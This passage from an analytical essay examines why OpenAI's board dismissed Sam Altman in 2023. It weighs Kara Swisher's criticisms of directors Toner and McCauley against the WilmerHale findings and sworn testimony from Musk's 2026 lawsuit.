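The lawyers at WilmerHale had the best opportunity to find out why the board dismissed Altman, since they could question the people involved and read the documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings on 8 March 2024. The lawyers traced the dismissal to a loss of trust between the board and Altman (Fortune, 2024). They found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Two months later, Taylor, the new chairman, repeated the findings on motive in a statement (Lincoln Daily News, *Ex-OpenAI board member provides her first detailed account of CEO ouster*). He said the lawyers had concluded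 that the old board did not act out of concern about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners.

If the summary is accurate, it seriously weakens the claim that effective altruists dismissed Altman to slow AI down. It fits Swisher's explanation better, though "loss of trust" isn't the same as a power struggle. The summary is closest to her post from the first night about a board that found Altman manipulative.

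The public has to take the summary largely on trust. Taylor and Summers, who chose the lawyers, had both joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for *The New Yorker*, said in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth* that the lawyers delivered their findings in oral briefings and that only a press release of about 800 words came out. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* discusses the magazine's further reporting that the inquiry was narrow and that people dispute what happened with those briefings. Without a written report, outsiders can't check how the lawyers separated a loss of trust from a concern about safety.

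The two explanations are hard to separate. Directors who believe their company may build something dangerous to everyone have reason to demand more honesty from its chief executive than directors of a grocery-delivery company would. Toner and McCauley may well have reasoned this way. If so, their views on AI risk affected how much distrust they could tolerate, even if no product or deadline was in dispute. But D'Angelo, who has no documented tie to effective altruism, voted with them.

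## Swisher's judgement of Toner, McCauley and the board, and the replies

Swisher thought the four directors who dismissed Altman had done it badly. "A clod of a board stays consistent to its cloddery," she posted. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus later quoted the line against her in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*. She told Bharara that the directors were inexperienced, that one of them had insulted the company in print, that nobody knew what Altman had failed to be candid about, and that a director had seemed willing to see OpenAI ruined. She said this within weeks of the crisis, when the directors had explained almost nothing. Most of the people involved have since testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose, and their testimony bears on all four complaints.

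### An inexperienced board

Swisher told CAFE's listeners that OpenAI's board was a "bad board" with little behind it except its own righteousness. She said it had tried to "kill the king, I guess, and missed" when it fired Sam Altman. "I guess they thought they had the room, but Sam had the room," she said. Microsoft had about a minute's notice of the firing, and employees who asked the directors for specifics got none.

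Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, largely agrees with her. When lawyers in Musk's case questioned him on 1 October 2025, he called the process "rushed" and said this was because the board was inexperienced "in board matters" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He had not expected OpenAI's staff to "feel strongly either way" about losing Altman.

The board's preparation was also thin. Sutskever had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo against Altman, in which he suggested colleagues they might want to question. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had not spoken to several of the people the memo discussed because "it didn't occur to me", and that he didn't remember the directors discussing whether to speak to them. The others may have made checks he didn't know about. But he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this",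 which suggests that the inquiry did not go well.

Swisher thought the directors had many other ways to handle a disagreement. For example, they could have hired lawyers to investigate or given Altman written conditions. Sutskever's answer is that if Altman had heard of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and he had waited at least a year until most board members were not obviously Altman's friends. This explains the secrecy before the vote, but not why the directors still gave the staff no examples after Altman was out.

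The directors had some reason to expect more support than they got. According to The Verge (2026), Toner testified that concerns from Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced the board's own. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, yet she soon wanted Altman back. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* highlights Toner's deposition remarks that Murati wasn't interested in telling her team what part her conversations had played. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "she didn't realize ...". The directors still made a serious mistake in relying on an ally who had not agreed to speak up.

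Swisher told Bharara that a board's job is to hire and fire the chief executive, and that "it is not to run the company, but they felt like they should". This criticism is weaker because she gave no example of the directors trying to run OpenAI. They fired the chief executive, which she had just said was a board's job.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, drew nearly the same line at the trial. He testified that a nonprofit's directors oversee its officers but do not manage it, and that they may properly fire a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and that his views on OpenAI's conduct assumed facts Musk's lawyers still had to prove. The general rule is uncontroversial, though, and it gives OpenAI's directors a wider duty than Swisher allowed. A company's directors can often forgive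 a difficult founder who makes the owners rich, but a nonprofit has no owners. Its directors have to judge whether he is serving its purpose, and they can't do that if he keeps things from them.

### Toner's paper and the Anthropic connection

Swisher thought Toner should have left the board before any of this. "You really can't write a piece if you're a board member insulting the company," she said.

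The piece was an AI safety paper that Toner co-wrote, published in October 2023. The Wall Street Journal's *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side* describes the passages that caused the trouble. The paper argued that the launch of ChatGPT had created a "sense of urgency inside major tech companies" and led them to rush out AI products to keep up, while Anthropic had avoided "stoking the flames of AI hype" by holding back its own chatbot. "Insulted" is a strong word for this, but a reader would certainly conclude that Anthropic had behaved better than OpenAI, where Toner was on the board.

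Sutskever again sides with Swisher. He found Toner's paper "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate", and at one point he supported removing her from the board. *The New Yorker* reported that Toner apologised to the other directors for not foreseeing how people might read the paper.

Toner replied that Altman then told her she had harmed OpenAI and approached the other directors one by one about removing her. When some of them compared notes, they concluded that he had given one director the false impression that another wanted Toner removed. *The New York Times* reported that McCauley was the director whose view he misrepresented. A person familiar with Altman's thinking told *The New Yorker* that he admitted to being "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate anyone. Toner says the directors were already talking seriously about dismissing him by then,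 so the quarrel over the paper confirmed their existing distrust.

Swisher suspected that Altman "might've been sneaky" in trying to remove Toner, but she dismissed it as the sort of thing that happens on boards. The directors disagreed with her about this. They could have decided that Toner's paper was inappropriate and asked her to leave, but to decide fairly they needed to know what each of them thought, and Altman, the chief executive, was the person telling them.

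Swisher also said that Toner was "very much through this other company called Anthropic". A listener could easily take this garbled remark to mean that Toner had worked there, but the *Journal*'s account of her career includes no such job. She had been a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants on effective altruist principles, and had then helped to set up the research centre at Georgetown where she still worked. Her link to Anthropic was a former manager, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, whose seat on OpenAI's board she took over in 2021. His wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic with her brother Dario. Toner had once been active in the effective altruism community, but told the *Journal* that it had "changed quite a lot since 2014, as have I".

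Swisher probably didn't know about a better piece of evidence. During the weekend of the crisis, the remaining directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies under Anthropic's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that he remembered Toner as the most supportive. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first contact. The talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he confirmed the talks at the trial. If he remembers correctly, Toner trusted Anthropic enough to consider handing OpenAI to it, but that doesn't show she was acting for Anthropic when she voted to dismiss Altman.

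### What Altman had not been candid about

When Bharara asked what was behind the statement that Altman had not been candid, Swisher answered, "I have no idea. And we don't to this day." This was a fair answer in November 2023. She then wondered whether the directors were upset about his investments, his fundraising in the Gulf states or his plans for a chip, and guessed, generously, that he had been "doing his job, looking around at things".

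Toner still declined to give details to the *Journal* that December, but she gave them on *The TED AI Show* on 28 May 2024. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. By her account, he had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident, but all four directors eventually "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Besides the dispute over her paper, she gave three examples.

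The directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. This is the most quoted of Toner's examples and probably the weakest. The underlying model had been available to developers for more than eight months, and OpenAI presented the chatbot as a research preview. *The Atlantic* reported that employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. Altman may have expected so little of the launch that he didn't think it worth a message to the board.

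Toner said Altman did not tell the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI said that it had put the fund in his name because this was the quickest way to start, that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no personal financial interest in the fund. He gave up ownership in the spring of 2024. OpenAI's explanation addresses whether he stood to profit, but not why he didn't tell the board.

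Toner said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so the directors couldn't tell how well those processes worked. She didn't name a model or give a date. This accusation is the most serious of the three, because checking on safety was central to the board's purpose.

Toner and McCauley had just published an article in *The Economist* arguing that if any AI company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI. They concluded from their time there that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". The article was McCauley's main public statement before the trial.

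Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine. They repeated WilmerHale's finding that safety was not the reason the board fired Altman, and added that the lawyers had interviewed dozens of people, including Toner and McCauley, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact, and regretted that Toner kept returning to the matter.

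Taylor and Summers's reply mostly rebuts a claim that Toner had not made. Months earlier, she had told the *Journal* that the reason for the dismissal was a lack of trust and had nothing to do with safety, and the lawyers also traced it to lost trust. Altman's openness with his new directors is also weak evidence of how he treated the old ones, because it came after they had dismissed him for not being open. Taylor and Summers did answer the ChatGPT example, with the point about the older model, but they did not reply to the other examples in any detail.

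The court record adds to Toner's account. Sutskever opened his memo by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He wrote it at the request of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, and thought the right response was to dismiss Altman. On 11 May 2026 he told the jury the same thing, and added that such behaviour did not help with "any grand goal", including building AGI safely.

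However, most or perhaps all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and he passed on her stories about Altman's earlier career without checking them. In one section, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go before OpenAI's internal safety board. Sutskever admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

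Murati has since said in recorded testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). This appears to be the episode in the memo, and her own testimony is much stronger evidence than his account. It also makes Toner's vague complaint about safety processes more believable. Murati also described a wider habit of Altman saying one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,'*).

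In video testimony about the directors' own experiences, McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had brought to the board. She described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour, and said she had heard that others at the company were copying his dishonesty. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that Toner testified there was "no one single cause" but a "pattern of behavior".

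Altman said under oath, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and attributed the trouble to "misunderstandings".

These witnesses are less independent than their number suggests, because much of what Sutskever knew came from Murati. Both also now run their own AI companies. But Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion, so he had a strong financial reason not to damage its chief executive. Toner and McCauley could speak from their own dealings with Altman on the board. Together, the witnesses' accounts make it hard to argue that the directors had no real grounds for saying Altman had not been "candid", even if some of their examples are weak.

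On 18 May 2026, the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman in less than two hours, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. The verdict did not settle whether the former directors were right about Altman's honesty, because the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. A jury could reject Musk's claims and still believe everything the directors said about Altman. In March 2024, Swisher had told Altman that an earlier suit of Musk's, in a California state court, was "nonsense" and would probably go away. Musk withdrew it that June, but in August he filed the federal case that went to trial.

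### "Consistent with the mission"

Swisher's last complaint to Bharara was that one of the directors had "allegedly said, 'Even if we have to ruin this company, it's for the best.'" She added, "Well then get off the board, same person," evidently meaning Toner again.

Toner did say something like it. According to the *Journal*, a lawyer for OpenAI warned the directors during the negotiations that their decision could bring the company down. Toner replied, "That would actually be consistent with the mission," which startled some of the executives in the room. Sutskever remembers the warning coming from the executives, who said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return and that this was inconsistent with its mission. He recalls Toner answering that it was consistent, and thinks she put it "even more directly than that".

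Toner said the lawyer had claimed that the directors would be breaking the law if they didn't resign at once, because they would be in breach of their fiduciary duties if the company collapsed. She took this as an "intimidation tactic" and argued that the board's duty was to see that AGI benefits humanity, and that OpenAI's survival was only a means to that end. She added that the directors "all worked very hard" to keep the company going.

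Swisher's version changes the meaning. Someone who says ruin would be "for the best" is recommending it, at least if it comes to that, whereas someone who says it would be "consistent with the mission" is claiming that the board's duty allows it. A medical charity that found its only drug was killing patients would serve its purpose by closing, and its directors could say so without wanting to close it. OpenAI's founders had deliberately set up their company so that closing it could also serve its mission.

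Sutskever could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which Toner would be right, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely 'No'". That answer seems right, because the directors had lost trust in one man and had not said that OpenAI's technology was about to hurt anyone. Toner was right about the principle, but she stated it at a terrible moment, to executives who were afraid of losing their company.

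### Was Swisher too close to Altman?

Marcus published his criticism of Swisher after Toner's interview in May 2024. He wrote that she had blocked him on X for defending the board. In his view, she had treated Altman as basically innocent, attacked people who were in effect whistleblowers, and protected a powerful friend. His main evidence of the friendship was that Altman had interviewed her on her book tour. He wrote that she should have disclosed the friendship and recused herself, and that reporters at several other outlets had investigated more deeply. As far as he knew, she had not commented on what Toner said.

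The book-tour event took place on 7 March 2024, the evening before OpenAI published the summary of the WilmerHale findings. Swisher told Altman that she enjoyed talking to him and hoped his company would be "the Google of this century and not the Netscape". She also teased him about reports that he was raising $7 trillion and told him he would have to pay for the copyrighted work his models used. When they discussed his dismissal, neither mentioned the accusation that he had misled his directors.

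Marcus's phrase "Sam the Innocent" overstates his case. Swisher wrote on the first night that the directors found Altman manipulative, and she later called him self-serving. She didn't hide the acquaintance either, and told Bharara that she had met Altman "when he was a kid". Marcus's point about the event is harder to answer, because a journalist who is still passing judgement on a boardroom fight shouldn't have the winner help to promote her book.

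Swisher has not answered Marcus, but she told Altman that evening that she took up the story because she wanted to correct false rumours about him. She also defended journalists who have a point of view, and approvingly quoted the CNN interviewer Christiane Amanpour's rule, "Be truthful, not neutral." Correcting a smear against Altman was a good reason to start reporting, but it gave her no particular reason to doubt the directors.

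Swisher's method may matter more than the friendship. She told the audience at City Arts & Lectures that she worked out much of what happened that weekend because "I knew all their personalities", so she could guess what they were doing and then follow it up. This works well for people like Altman, whom she had known since his first start-up. There is little sign that she knew Toner, and even less that she knew McCauley. She never named McCauley to Bharara, and mentioned her only as one of "the two women board members" who had "a point of view on the dangers of AI". Yet McCauley had joined the board in November 2018, about three years before Toner, and had watched Altman for longer. Swisher judged McCauley only as part of the board and didn't discuss what McCauley herself had said or done.

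Swisher returned to the subject on 22 May 2025, when she interviewed two reporters with new books about OpenAI, Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal* and Karen Hao, who writes for *The Atlantic*. Two months earlier, Hagey had published a long article on the "misdirection" behind Altman's dismissal. Musk's lawyer later showed the article to Sutskever at his deposition. The description of the *On with Kara Swisher* episode, *Sam Altman, OpenAI and the Future of Artificial (General) Intelligence* (2025), lists among its topics the dismissal, by then known as "The Blip", and how Altman used OpenAI's nonprofit status to recruit researchers. It does not mention any change in Swisher's view. No direct reply from her to Toner's account has come to light, nor has any comment from her on the 2026 testimony.
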